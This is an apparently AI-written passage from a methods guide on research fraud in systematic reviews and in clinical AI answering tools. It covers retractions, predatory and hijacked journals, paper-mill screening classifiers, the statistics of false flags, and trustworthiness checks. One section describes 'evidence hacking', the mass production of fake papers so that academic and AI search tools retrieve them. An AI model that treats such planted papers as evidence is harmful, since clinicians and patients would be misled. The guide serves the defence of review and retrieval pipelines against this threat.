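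It is worth spending an hour to repeat the check just before publishing a review, though this step is easy to skip. George Washington University's library notes that months can pass between the original search and publication, and that journals may correct or retract articles in that time. If an included study is retracted after the review is published, the review often goes uncorrected.

A clinical tool that answers questions live has no publication date, so it needs to check for retractions every time it answers. It makes sense to filter out retracted studies as the tool retrieves documents, then check the DOIs in the finished answer. The second check is needed because a model can repeat a retracted finding from its training even when the retrieved documents contain no retracted studies. Labenbacher and colleagues favour checks after the answer because developers can't remove a retracted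 paper from a model that has already learned from it.

### False papers that no journal has retracted

Even a perfect check finds only papers that journals have already retracted. Journals now retract about two in every 1,000 papers each year, and the Retraction Watch database lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Anton Sokolov, the researcher behind these figures, says the rate measures clean-up, not how much bad research remains. Most false papers are never retracted, partly because publishers act only on what they can prove and paper sales usually happen in private messages.

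When journals do retract papers, they often take years. The Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid investigations into suspected paper-mill activity (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026). Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, had put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it in May 2025. A reviewer who ran every step above in September 2026 would have found no retraction for any of the 119 papers, but could have looked up the journal and seen that it had been removed from Web of Science.

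## Judging the journal or preprint server

A journal's record can give reviewers reason to doubt a paper long before any retraction, as *Bioengineered*'s removal from Web of Science did. Checking the record is quick, and a script can do it for hundreds of papers at once. But the check can mislead, because sound studies sometimes appear in bad journals and false ones in good journals.

### Predatory and hijacked journals

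Many open-access journals charge authors a fee for each paper and let anyone read it for free. A predatory journal takes the fee without carrying out the peer review it claims. It earns more by accepting more papers, so it has little reason to reject any. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* (Watson and Zhang, 2025) examined 25 journals from a publisher that the US Federal Trade Commission had recognised as predatory. Most displayed a false impact factor or another false citation score, and some advertised very fast publication. Cabells (2026), a company that sells access to a list of suspect journals, counted 20,274 at the end of January, up from 15,000 in 2021, though part of the rise comes from a recent upgrade to its database.

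A hijacked journal copies the title and registration number (ISSN) of a real one and collects fees in its name. Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two methods. Fraudsters may build a website for a journal that exists only in print, so that the fake is the only version online, or they may wait for a real journal's web address to expire and register it themselves. The *Russian Law Journal* lost its address in this second way after it ceased publication. The hijackers accepted hundreds of papers from many disciplines, and Web of Science indexed them.

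Abalkina also compiles the Hijacked Journal Checker, a free list hosted by Retraction Watch. According to the site, the list passed 400 entries in late 2025 and grows by 70 to 80 a year. In one study she cites there, 66% of the sampled papers from hijacked journals contained plagiarism.

### How the papers reach AI search tools

Google Scholar is the easiest index to get a paper into. Haider and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, explain that its crawlers select papers mainly by technical criteria, that any author can upload a paper for it to index, and that users cannot limit a search to peer-reviewed work.

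A paper can appear in PubMed even if the National Library of Medicine has not selected its journal. The library selects the journals in MEDLINE, PubMed's core, but PubMed also lists papers from PubMed Central, a free archive where researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health must deposit their papers. In *Publishing trends of journals with manuscripts in PubMed Central*, Topper and Boehr (2018) studied journals that the library had not selected but whose papers entered PubMed this way.

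Scopus vets journals before indexing them, but Abalkina identified 67 hijacked journals that had got past its checks since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus had indexed papers from the fake journal, in 23 Scopus's link to the journal's homepage led to the fake site, and in 11 both had happened. Elsevier, which owns Scopus, announced in December 2023 that it would remove all the homepage links, according to The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024). That change does not remove fake papers already in the index.

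Studies from suspected predatory journals can also enter a review through older reviews. *Management of impacted fetal head at cesarean birth*, a review of obstetric techniques, found seven studies from publishers or journals on Beall's List, a catalogue of suspected predatory publishers started by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. All seven came from the reference lists of earlier reviews, and none was in the databases the reviewers had searched.

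An AI search tool can return anything in its index. Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all use Semantic Scholar, which holds more than 200 million publications, according to Times Higher Education's *Beyond search*. No published test seems to have measured how often these tools return papers from predatory journals, so a review team should run the checks below on its own tool's results.

### How often reviews include these studies

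Published estimates of how often systematic reviews include studies from suspect journals differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Ottwell, Hightower and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Primary Studies Published in Predatory Journals*, found that 31 of 100 systematic reviews from the top five dermatology journals included at least one such study. Boulos, Rothfus and colleagues (2022), in *A descriptive study found low prevalence of presumed predatory publications*, counted individual citations in 321 Cochrane reviews and flagged 75 of 6,965, or about 1%. If those 75 were scattered at random, about one Cochrane review in five would contain at least one, which is closer to the dermatology result.

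The dermatology figure also depends heavily on one journal, the *Indian Journal of Dermatology, Venereology, and Leprology*, which published about half of the suspect studies. It counted as suspect because the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) had removed it for not following best practice. PubMed and Embase both cover the journal, and treating it as legitimate would bring the figure well below 31%.

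Other counts cover all citations, including passing mentions. Ross-White, Godfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Predatory publications in evidence syntheses*, found 157 systematic reviews that cited papers from one predatory publisher. Watson and Zhang found 137 systematic reviews and seven practice guidelines that cited their 25 journals. They also describe an analysis of 78 reviews that cited predatory journals. About two-thirds of those reviews relied substantively on the papers they cited.

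*Meta-epidemiological study of publication integrity, and quality of conduct and reporting* (Hayden, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparison of quality. It examined all 279 trials in a Cochrane review of exercise for chronic low back pain. Presumed predatory journals had published 9% of them. These trials had 2.7 times the odds of a high risk of bias compared with the others, and none was registered, compared with 28% of the others. Their effect sizes did not appear to be inflated, although with only about 25 such trials, a modest inflation could have gone unnoticed. The result fits small, careless trials better than fabricated positive results.

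Removing such studies has changed little in the few reviews that tried it. Rice, Skidmore and Cobey (2021), in *Dealing with predatory journal articles captured in systematic reviews*, dropped four of the 71 trials in their review of therapies for people on opioid treatment and found no differences. In the obstetric review, dropping the seven suspect studies mostly made no substantial difference, although some large differences between techniques shrank. Several of the seven studies reported such similar patient data that the reviewers could not tell whether they were counting the same patients more than once. A literature search in April 2024 for *Understanding the influence of predatory journals* found only seven articles on how predatory publishing affects systematic reviews, so it is not yet known how typical these two reviews are.

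### AI-written papers and "evidence hacking"

Haider and colleagues looked for papers written with undeclared use of ChatGPT by searching Google Scholar for two phrases the chatbot often produced at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They retrieved 227 papers and judged that 139 had used ChatGPT deceptively or without declaring it. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers, mostly on preprint servers. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 web addresses, so a retraction by the original journal would leave many unmarked copies online.

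They warned of "evidence hacking", the "strategic and coordinated malicious manipulation of society's evidence base". Someone could mass-produce papers on a disputed subject and write them so that academic search engines find them easily. The study doesn't show that anyone has done this. Its method found only papers whose authors had carelessly left in a chatbot's stock phrases. A paper with undeclared AI text can also still report real data.

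The two phrases are typical of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so repeating the search today would reveal little. A later audit of nearly 2.5 million PubMed papers instead looked for references to papers that don't exist. *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (Price, 2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023. The figure was one in 458 for 2025, and by early 2026 (January and most of February) it had reached one in 277. An invented reference doesn't prove that the study is false either, but it suggests that nobody checked the text, and these papers are in PubMed rather than on the fringes of Google Scholar. False papers have also been planted deliberately since then, as with bixonimania, an invented disease that spread from a preprint server.

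### Looking up a journal

Lists of suspect journals are the oldest check. Beall stopped updating his list in 2017, although others maintain successors, and Cabells charges for access to its list. Such lists also conflict with lists of approved journals. *Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) includes a comparison of two lists of each kind, in which 72 journals were listed as both approved and suspect.

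DOAJ lists more than 22,000 open-access journals that volunteers have vetted by hand. A listing is fairly good evidence that a journal is legitimate, but absence is weak evidence against it, because DOAJ doesn't cover subscription journals. The list also leans strongly towards English-language journals and Western institutions, as Florath notes in *Aletheia-Probe* (2026), so a legitimate regional journal may well be missing.

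Index staff usually remove a journal because they found a problem, but they rarely explain what it was. Web of Science dropped 86 journals in 2023 and gave only a stock explanation, that they did not meet one or more quality criteria. A reviewer can't tell from this whether the peer review was fake or when the problem began, and a trial the journal published ten years earlier may be unaffected. A journal dropped by one index may also remain in another. *Editorial Predictors of the Discontinuation of Open Access Scientific Journals in Scopus* identified 58 journals that Scopus had discontinued by June 2025 but DOAJ still listed.

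Titles are useless for spotting a hijacked journal, because the real journal has the same one. The reviewer has to compare the exact web address with the entries in the Hijacked Journal Checker. A script that matches on titles will condemn the genuine journal along with the clone. The checker can only list clones that someone has found, so Abalkina suggests other signs:

- a DOI that doesn't start with 10, which is always fake
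- a real DOI that Crossref shows under a different publisher
- papers on subjects unrelated to the journal's title
- a recent, anonymous registration of the web address

Automated screening of journals is not yet good enough to rely on. In *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, Lius reports about 75% accuracy for an AI tool that Daniel Acuña's team at the University of Colorado Boulder trained on DOAJ's decisions. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals*, the tool flagged 1,437 of 15,191 journals. The team estimated that 1,092 of those were truly questionable, and the tool missed about 1,780 others. Three-quarters of its flags were therefore right, but it found only 38% of the questionable journals. Šamárek and Martinek describe another tool that scored almost perfectly in its developers' own tests, then flagged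 44 of 50 prestigious journals on a *Financial Times* list. Many fake journals used to be recognizable by their crude websites, but *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that generative AI now makes polished websites easy to produce.

Florath offers a free program, also called Aletheia-Probe, that looks up a whole bibliography in many of these sources and shows where they conflict. It returns "unknown" when there is little evidence, which Florath warns will often happen with legitimate regional journals. Florath has not yet published a validation of the program.

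### Excluding by journal or assessing each study

The argument for excluding studies from predatory journals is that nobody competent may have checked them, and that looking up a journal is far quicker than appraising a study. Ottwell and colleagues describe a consensus that reviewers should leave such studies out. *How should we handle predatory journals in evidence synthesis*, a survey of 264 specialists, found no such consensus. Of the respondents, 39% considered the studies eligible if they were first judged high-quality, and 13% if their results were validated. Almost a fifth found the definition of a predatory journal hard to apply.

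The journal a study appears in is some guide to its reliability. *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor*, which drew on 455 Cochrane meta-analyses, reports that results from such journals are closer to the "truth". But excluding studies because of their journal discards sound work, and the loss falls mostly on poorer countries. Amboka, Sindi and colleagues (2025), in *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus*, examined 1,116 journals hosted in Africa and found that 63.2% were in neither Scopus nor Google Scholar's journal rankings. This figure overstates how hard the journals are to find, because the rankings leave out small journals whose papers may still appear in an ordinary Google Scholar search. Admitting only indexed journals would remove many of the studies they publish, including some that may be the only evidence from the patients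 concerned. Jennifer Byrne, a research-integrity investigator at the University of Sydney, told Lius that some researchers publish in questionable journals because they cannot afford the fees elsewhere.

Excluding every trial from a presumed predatory journal also leaves most of the problem in place. About 209 of the 279 back-pain trials showed no sign of registration or a published protocol, and more than 180 of those 209 would have stayed in the review. Respected journals publish false papers too. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* flagged more than 10% of the 2022 papers in the top tenth of cancer journals as resembling the products of paper mills.

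The evidence supports using the journal to decide which studies get a closer look. Rice and colleagues propose a workable procedure, in which the review team states in its protocol how it will handle suspect journals. The team accepts an open-access journal if it is listed in DOAJ or in the member directory of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an industry body. Otherwise the team reads the journal's website and classes the journal as predatory if it has two or more salient features of predatory journals. Studies from journals classed as predatory stay in the review, and the team reports the result with and without them.

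Before starting this procedure, the team should check the journal's web address, because a clone of a DOAJ-listed journal would pass the first step. It should treat a paper from a hijacked journal as an unreviewed manuscript rather than exclude it, since some authors are victims of the scam and their studies may be real. Exclusion makes more sense for a clinical tool that answers questions live, because there is no time for someone to appraise each study. Limiting the tool's index to vetted journals is a reasonable default, provided that the vendor tells users what this leaves out.

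### Preprints

A preprint is a manuscript posted online before peer review. Servers such as medRxiv screen submissions for obvious problems and label them as not peer reviewed. A predatory journal may give a paper no more scrutiny than that while claiming that reviewers approved it.

Preprints can make important results available sooner. The RECOVERY trial's finding that dexamethasone reduced deaths in severe COVID-19 appeared on medRxiv in June 2020, weeks before the journal version. Reviews that exclude all preprints also miss finished studies that never reach a journal, which may be the ones with disappointing results. But Research Square hosted an Egyptian trial that reported a dramatic benefit from ivermectin, and withdrew it in July 2021 after a student found copied text and repeated patient records. Both trials were preprints about treating COVID-19, so reviewers could not have told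 them apart by the type of venue.

A team's policy on preprints should match its policy on suspect journals. UNB Libraries' *Predatory Journals and Article Retractions* notes that a review that accepts other unreviewed work has a weaker case for barring papers from predatory journals. The simplest consistent rule is to admit both, appraise them as unreviewed reports and also show the result with them excluded. For preprints, the team should also record the version it used, check for a withdrawal notice or a journal version just before publishing the review, and count a preprint and its journal version as one study.

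## Screening for paper-mill products

Paper mills sell whole papers and places on author lists. Most customers are paying for publication in an indexed journal, which counts towards a degree or a promotion. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 adverts from seven mills, of which 12,012 mentioned Scopus and 5,136 mentioned Web of Science. Checking the journal therefore misses many mill products, and a review team also needs ways to recognise them from the paper itself.

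### From template to publication

Mills earn more by producing manuscripts quickly, so they work from templates. One abstract might report that a certain molecule slows the growth of a type of lung cancer by acting on a particular gene, and the next might use the same sentences with a different molecule, cancer and gene. Molecular cancer research suits this method because the data are easy to fake and few peer reviewers know the field well enough to notice.

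The mill then sells the author list one place at a time. Many adverts give the topic, the rank of the target journal and a price for each open place. The median asking price in the seven mills' adverts was $788 for first author and $420 for fifth, and the highest asking price was $5,631. Richardson and colleagues chose mills whose adverts were easy to collect, so these prices are only a rough guide to the whole market.

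Paper mills send the same manuscript to several journals at once and return to journals that have accepted their work before. Some also pay editors. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation that found a mill had offered one editor $3,000 for each accepted paper. Other work by Richardson describes brokers in a wide network of editors and authors who cooperate to get papers published. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years of buying Hindawi.

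Mills have learned to defeat searches for a paper's title among their adverts. They often change the text between advert and publication. When one Russian mill realised that researchers were monitoring its site, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles derived from published articles. Anyone who had matched those titles to the literature would have accused thousands of uninvolved authors.

### What a mill leaves behind

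Reused images are the easiest sign of a paper mill to show to someone else. Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (November 2026) reported that the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* had retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats. The study's images, which included western blots, had also appeared in 23 unrelated papers. A western blot uses dark bands to show which proteins a sample contains. Blots look much alike, so a mill can relabel the same bands as a different protein in a different disease.

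Another trace comes from software that swaps words for synonyms to get copied text past plagiarism checkers. It also swaps words inside technical terms, so "breast cancer" can become "bosom peril" and "artificial intelligence" can become "counterfeit consciousness". Research-integrity investigators call these "tortured phrases". They are good evidence that someone disguised copied text, although the data in the paper may still be real.

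The author list can look wrong too. Porter and McIntosh (2024) point out in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* that people who buy slots on the same paper usually don't know each other, so they are unlikely to publish together again. A real research group normally has a senior member and a history of joint papers. The citations may also be odd, because mills cite their own papers, possibly as a paid service.

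Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A laboratory can paste in the wrong blot by mistake, and a new international collaboration will include people who have not worked together before.

### A classifier trained on retracted papers

The largest screening study so far uses only the wording of titles and abstracts. Baptiste Scancar and colleagues published it in the *BMJ* in January 2026 as *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to distinguish 2,202 cancer papers that Retraction Watch had tagged as paper-mill retractions from 2,202 matched papers that they presumed genuine. The classifier scores each sentence of a title and abstract for its resemblance to mill text, then averages the scores.

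Scancar and colleagues tested it on two sets of papers that it had not seen:

| Test set | Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Presumed genuine papers passed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers from the Retraction Watch set and its controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Suspected mill papers listed by image investigators, with new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

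The classifier also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found misidentified cell lines or wrong or unverifiable gene sequences. It does not check for these errors, so the result is independent support for the classifier, although honest laboratories make the same errors.

Scancar and colleagues then ran the classifier on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.9%. The flagged share of each year's papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the fall: publishers are acting against paper mills, mills have moved to new templates written with AI, or PubMed has not finished listing recent papers. The second would mean that the classifier is missing more mill papers, but we can't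 tell from the counts alone whether that is happening.

The flags are concentrated in laboratory research. The classifier flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer, but under 2% of those on epidemiology, supportive care or health policy. Scancar and colleagues left out papers that PubMed labels as clinical trials, because they expect mills to use different templates for trials. A team that runs this classifier on randomised trials therefore has no measure of its accuracy on them.

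### Why a flag is not proof

The classifier measures resemblance to papers that journals have already retracted. A genuine paper can resemble them because a mill copied it, its authors learned to write from similar papers, or it covers a topic that mills often write about. The training labels are also uncertain, because the "paper mill" tag records how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted a publisher's notice, and publishers investigate in different ways.

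A more serious problem is the choice of genuine papers. Scancar and colleagues wanted controls that were unlikely to include undetected fakes, so they took a third from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third from four elite journals, and most of the rest from highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 of the 2,202 controls, about 5%, came from institutions in mainland China. The controls therefore include almost no genuine but routine papers from Chinese provincial hospitals, and the 96% and 99% figures are little evidence of how often the classifier would wrongly flag one.

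The classifier flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, compared with 2% of American ones. The mill papers it missed gave Scancar and colleagues some reassurance that it is not too hard on Chinese authors, but they are not evidence of how often it wrongly flags genuine Chinese papers. Chinese institutions accounted for 90% of the missed papers and only 47% of the validation papers overall. However, about half of the validation papers were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese for the overall share to reach 47%. The classifier therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others.

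The classifier flagged 2% of American papers, so its false-alarm rate for them cannot be much higher than that and is probably low. For Chinese papers, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of more than 36%, which is too high to be useful. The true rate may be far lower, but measuring it would require a large sample of Chinese papers checked by hand. Scancar and colleagues recommend such checks for future work.

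### Working out how often flags are right

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a detector catches 87% of false papers and passes 95% of genuine ones, and 100 papers in a field of 1,000 are false. It flags 87 of the false papers and 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so 66% of its 132 flags are correct.

In a field where only ten of 1,000 papers are false, the same detector would flag about nine of them, along with about 50 of the 990 genuine papers. Only 15% of the papers it flagged would be false.

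The table repeats the calculation with the accuracy Scancar and colleagues measured in each of their two tests. The middle column uses an earlier estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills.

| Accuracy used | Flags that are right if 10% of papers are false | If 3% are false | If 1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 66% | 35% | 15% |
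| Retraction Watch test: 87% and 96% | 69% | 38% | 17% |
| Image investigators' test: 87% and 99% | 92% | 76% | 50% |

Scancar and colleagues give a figure of about 70% for a field in which 10% of papers are false. The last two rows show how much depends on specificity, since raising it from 96% to 99% removes about four-fifths of the false alarms.

We can also work backwards from the 9.9% of papers flagged to estimate the share that are really false. With the accuracy from the Retraction Watch test, about 6.7% of the cancer papers would be mill products and 59% of the flags would be correct. With the accuracy from the other test, those figures would be 10.4% and 92%. The number of correct flags would then be between roughly 153,000 and 241,000, but this range assumes that the control papers were typical of genuine cancer research, which they were not. The estimate supports the conclusion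 that mills are a large problem in this field, but it can't show whether any particular paper is false.

The absence of a flag is more informative in some fields than in others. In the example field where 10% of papers are false, only 1.5% of unflagged papers are false, so the absence of a flag usefully reduces doubt if the detector was built for that kind of paper.

### Formulaic papers from real data

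Some mass-produced papers use only real data. Any researcher can now get records from large health surveys and registries, and AI tools can search these records for a correlation and write it up. The resulting papers tend to follow one pattern, reporting an association between a predictor and a disease in a particular population, based on an open dataset.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 such datasets in their title or abstract. They used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast 2023 to 2025. Nine datasets had a 2025 count above the forecast's 95% interval, including NHANES (a US survey of health and nutrition), UK Biobank, the Global Burden of Disease Study and FAERS (the US register of suspected drug side effects). Together, the nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025,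 three times the 7,655 in 2022. That was 11,577 more than forecast, about half of the nine datasets' 2025 total.

Each forecast uses only nine years of data, so the exact excess is uncertain, but the rise is too steep to be an artefact of the method. The number of papers using CDC WONDER, a US database that includes death records, increased 17-fold in three years, while the number mentioning "genomics", which Spick and colleagues used for comparison, increased 1.4-fold.

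It is harder to show that mills are responsible. Spick and colleagues point to increasingly similar titles. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of CDC WONDER titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025, but no word in UK Biobank titles gained more than four percentage points. Honest researchers also write faster with AI, and some reporting guidelines encourage authors to name the database in the title or abstract. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a study of the CDC WONDER papers by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, attributes the wider surge only partly to mills and other unethical actors. The counts are good evidence of mass production but weaker evidence of fraud.

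The findings can mislead even the people who publish them. If someone tests 200 factors unrelated to depression for a link with it in NHANES, using the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten will pass by chance. Each can become a paper that reports a real analysis of real data but omits the roughly 190 tests that found no significant link. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* examined 341 NHANES papers that each tied one predictor to one condition. Many used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, and their authors did not account for the risk of false discoveries. An average of four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

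Some publishers have responded with blanket rules. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. These rules will stop many poor papers and some good ones, but they don't affect the thousands already in print.

A review team's first precaution is to group observational studies by dataset. Six NHANES papers on the same question analyze some of the same people, so pooling them as independent studies makes the result look far more precise than it is. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) lists warning signs for screening: formulaic titles, no registration before the analysis, implausibly large effects, and no correction for multiple tests. NHANES data are free to download, so a team can also rerun a doubtful analysis with every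 available year. If the association disappears, the original choice of years probably produced it.

### The Pharmakon network

Mill papers have entered systematic reviews, and papers linked to one authorship-for-sale scheme have reached clinical guidelines. The scheme, which called itself the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, operated mainly from 2019 to 2022. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes how investigators uncovered it.

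In March 2022 an academic complained on Twitter that another paper had plagiarised theirs. Investigators noticed that the accused paper's corresponding author had given two Hotmail addresses, identical except that one had a dash where the other had an underscore. The paper's funder, the Pharmakon network, had no entry in a standard registry of research organisations. A full-text search for "Pharmakon Neuroscience" then found well over 100 other publications. One graduate student was an author on all of them and had 343 verified peer reviews, far more than expected at that career stage.

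A cleaned-up version of that search, run in January 2026, found 120 publications by 312 authors. They listed 232 affiliations, of which 51 were hotels, conferences, private addresses or other entities that do no research. The papers would have passed nearly all the other checks. Most had appeared with established publishers such as Elsevier and Springer Nature, and half had more than 40 citations. By late 2025, more than three years after the exposure, journals had retracted three of them.

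McIntosh (2026) studied the network's influence in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, posted on August 31. In a dataset of nearly 2,000 publications, clinical guidelines cited 12, policy documents cited 57, and patents cited 480. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced after the network was exposed in 2022, more than 90% continued to publish and 23% were linked to a grant.

The jump from 120 publications to nearly 2,000 is hard to explain. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes the larger set as papers on which at least one author listed the network as an affiliation. But the January search covered full texts, including affiliations, and found only 140 items before exclusions. The larger set may include other papers by the same authors. If so, some of the 12 papers cited in guidelines could be sound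 work by people who had once bought a place on a bad paper or had not known what they were joining.

A guideline can also cite a paper without basing any recommendation on it, so the 12 papers are not evidence that anyone received the wrong treatment. They are a list for guideline panels to check, and a panel could quickly find each citation and see whether a recommendation depends on it.

The case shows the value of looking up unfamiliar funders and institutes, which few review teams do. The check takes a minute or two, and if a funder or institute doesn't seem to exist, a full-text search for its name can reveal other papers that list it.

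### Other tools, and what fluent AI text does to them

The Problematic Paper Screener, which Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov introduced in 2022, is the most useful free tool for a review team. It searches the literature for known tortured phrases and lists the papers that contain them for people to reassess. It also lists papers that cite retracted work. Commercial image checkers such as Imagetwin and Proofig look for duplicated figures within a paper and compare its figures with a database of published ones.

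Publishers have their own screening tools, including Wiley's Paper Mill Detection Service and the STM Integrity Hub, a shared platform run by the publishers' trade association. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) names both but gives no accuracy figures for either. The hub can detect when someone has sent the same manuscript to several publishers at once, which nobody outside those publishers could see. Review teams can't query the hub, and they benefit only if publishers act on what it finds.

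Almost all these tools were built when paper mills wrote badly. Language models have since improved mills' writing, and this affects some tools more than others.

| Method | What it detects | Effect of fluent AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured-phrase search | Clumsy synonyms for technical terms | Removes most of the signal from new papers |
| Text classifier (Scancar and colleagues) | Wording similar to retracted mill papers | Weakens it as templates change, until someone retrains it |
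| AI-text detector | Wording typical of language models | Makes it less relevant, because honest authors use AI too |
| Image checker | Figures that have appeared before | None from the text, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match |
| Duplicate-submission check | One manuscript at several journals | Could weaken it if a mill rewords each copy |
| Author and funder check | Strangers as co-authors, organisations that don't exist | Little, because rewriting the text doesn't change the authors' history |

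A language model can paraphrase a stolen paragraph without writing "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". A phrase search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a paper from 2026 is genuine, but the search is still worth running on older papers, which make up most of the studies in a typical review.

Detectors of AI-written text are a poor replacement. Developers train them on the output of existing models, so the detectors lag behind new models. They also make odd mistakes. Dominy recalls a detector that rated the US Declaration of Independence as 98.51% AI-generated. Even a perfect detector would not show that a study is fabricated, since AI-written papers can report real data. Invented references are a sign of AI text that is easier to verify.

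Better prose does not affect image checkers, which will continue to find recycled blots in older papers. But mills can now avoid recycling by generating a new blot for each paper. Image checkers also help less with reviews of trials than with reviews of laboratory work, because many trial reports contain only tables and simple charts.

Checks on authors and funders should stay effective longest. McIntosh compares them to checking a painting's provenance, because forging a painting is easier than forging the records that trace it back to the artist. The comparison is persuasive, though McIntosh works for Digital Science, which sells the publication database that these checks use. Mills can adapt by selling slots to people who already work together, or by putting the same customers on several papers. Porter and McIntosh expect the mill papers that survive peer review to have more convincing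 author networks than those that don't.

### Acting on a flag

A team should screen every included study before anyone knows how each one affects the result, because reviewers may be tempted to look harder at a trial that contradicts the conclusion. An author's country should not count as a warning sign, because the text classifier may already give it too much weight.

One flag is a reason to read the paper closely, and a second sign of a different kind makes it much more likely that the paper is false. In the illustrative field where 1% of papers are false, a flag from one detector is right 15% of the time. If a second, equally accurate check also flags the paper, the chance that it is false rises to 75%. This holds only if the two checks are independent. A formulaic title adds little to a formulaic abstract because the two are nearly the same evidence, whereas a blot from someone else's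 paper would add much more.

When several signs suggest that a paper came from a mill, the team should check whether the study took place as reported, ask the authors for their data and tell the journal. The published review should state what the team could not verify but should not call the paper a mill product, because some of the listed authors may not know how their names came to be on it.

Three journals already use the Scancar classifier on cancer manuscripts under a similar rule. Their editors never reject a submission because of a flag alone, and they don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't learn from them.

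The developer of a clinical answering tool would do better to keep flagged papers searchable, lower their rank, and have a person check any that would be the main support for an answer. On the estimates above, automatically removing every flagged cancer paper from the index would discard between about 20,000 and 108,000 genuine papers, along with more than a third of all cancer research from China.

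## Deciding whether a trial can be trusted

A fabricated trial can appear in a respected journal, carry no retraction notice and show no signs of a paper mill. To catch it, reviewers need a trustworthiness assessment, which checks whether the study took place as reported and whether its data are credible. Cochrane calls a study whose data or findings are in serious doubt a "problematic study". The term covers honest error as well as fraud, because reviewers usually can't tell from a paper which it is.

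### The 21 checks in INSPECT-SR

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing randomised trials, with 21 questions in four domains. The reviewer answers each question with yes, no, unclear or not applicable, and a "yes" always means a possible problem. The reviewer needs only the published paper and related public documents, such as the trial's registry entry.

| Domain | What the reviewer looks for |
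|---|---|
| Post-publication notices (3 checks) | A retraction; an expression of concern or similar notice; such notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency (5 checks) | Doubtful ethical approval; late or missing registration; conflicts between the registration and the paper; implausible recruitment; methods too ambitious for the reported resources |
| Text and figures (2 checks) | Text or tables that also appear elsewhere or don't fit the study; manipulated or duplicated figures |
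| Results (11 checks) | Participants who don't meet the entry criteria; implausible group sizes, starting characteristics, dropout or outcomes; conflicts within the paper or between papers on the same trial; impossible averages and wrong statistics |

Some checks on a trial's results need only arithmetic, but many others need knowledge of the disease. If a paper reported that one district hospital enrolled 300 patients with a rare tumour in six months, a specialist would know that such a hospital might see five in that time. A specialist should also doubt a year-long trial in frail heart patients in which nobody died, moved away or stopped attending.

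The registration checks depend on dates. Researchers are supposed to enter a trial in a public registry before they enrol the first participant, and the registry records the registration date. The entry also lists the planned outcomes and sample size, which the reviewer can compare with the paper.

After each domain, the reviewer records "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". No formula or count of "yes" answers determines the judgement. A retraction is usually enough for "serious concerns", but most single problems are not. The overall judgement should be at least as severe as the worst domain, and "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "serious concerns" overall. Quick, decisive checks come first, and a reviewer who reaches "serious concerns" at any point can stop.

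Wilkinson and colleagues recommend assessing the trustworthiness of every eligible trial before rating its risk of bias or extracting its data, since that work is wasted if the trial is later excluded. Two reviewers assess each trial separately and then agree on a judgement, and ideally at least one of them knows the subject. The team excludes trials with serious concerns from the review. If a trial raises only some concerns, the team keeps it but also shows the result without such trials.

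Forty people tested a draft of the tool and took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that speed, two reviewers who each assessed all 30 eligible trials in a review would need about 45 hours in total, not counting discussion or letters to authors, though practice should make them faster.

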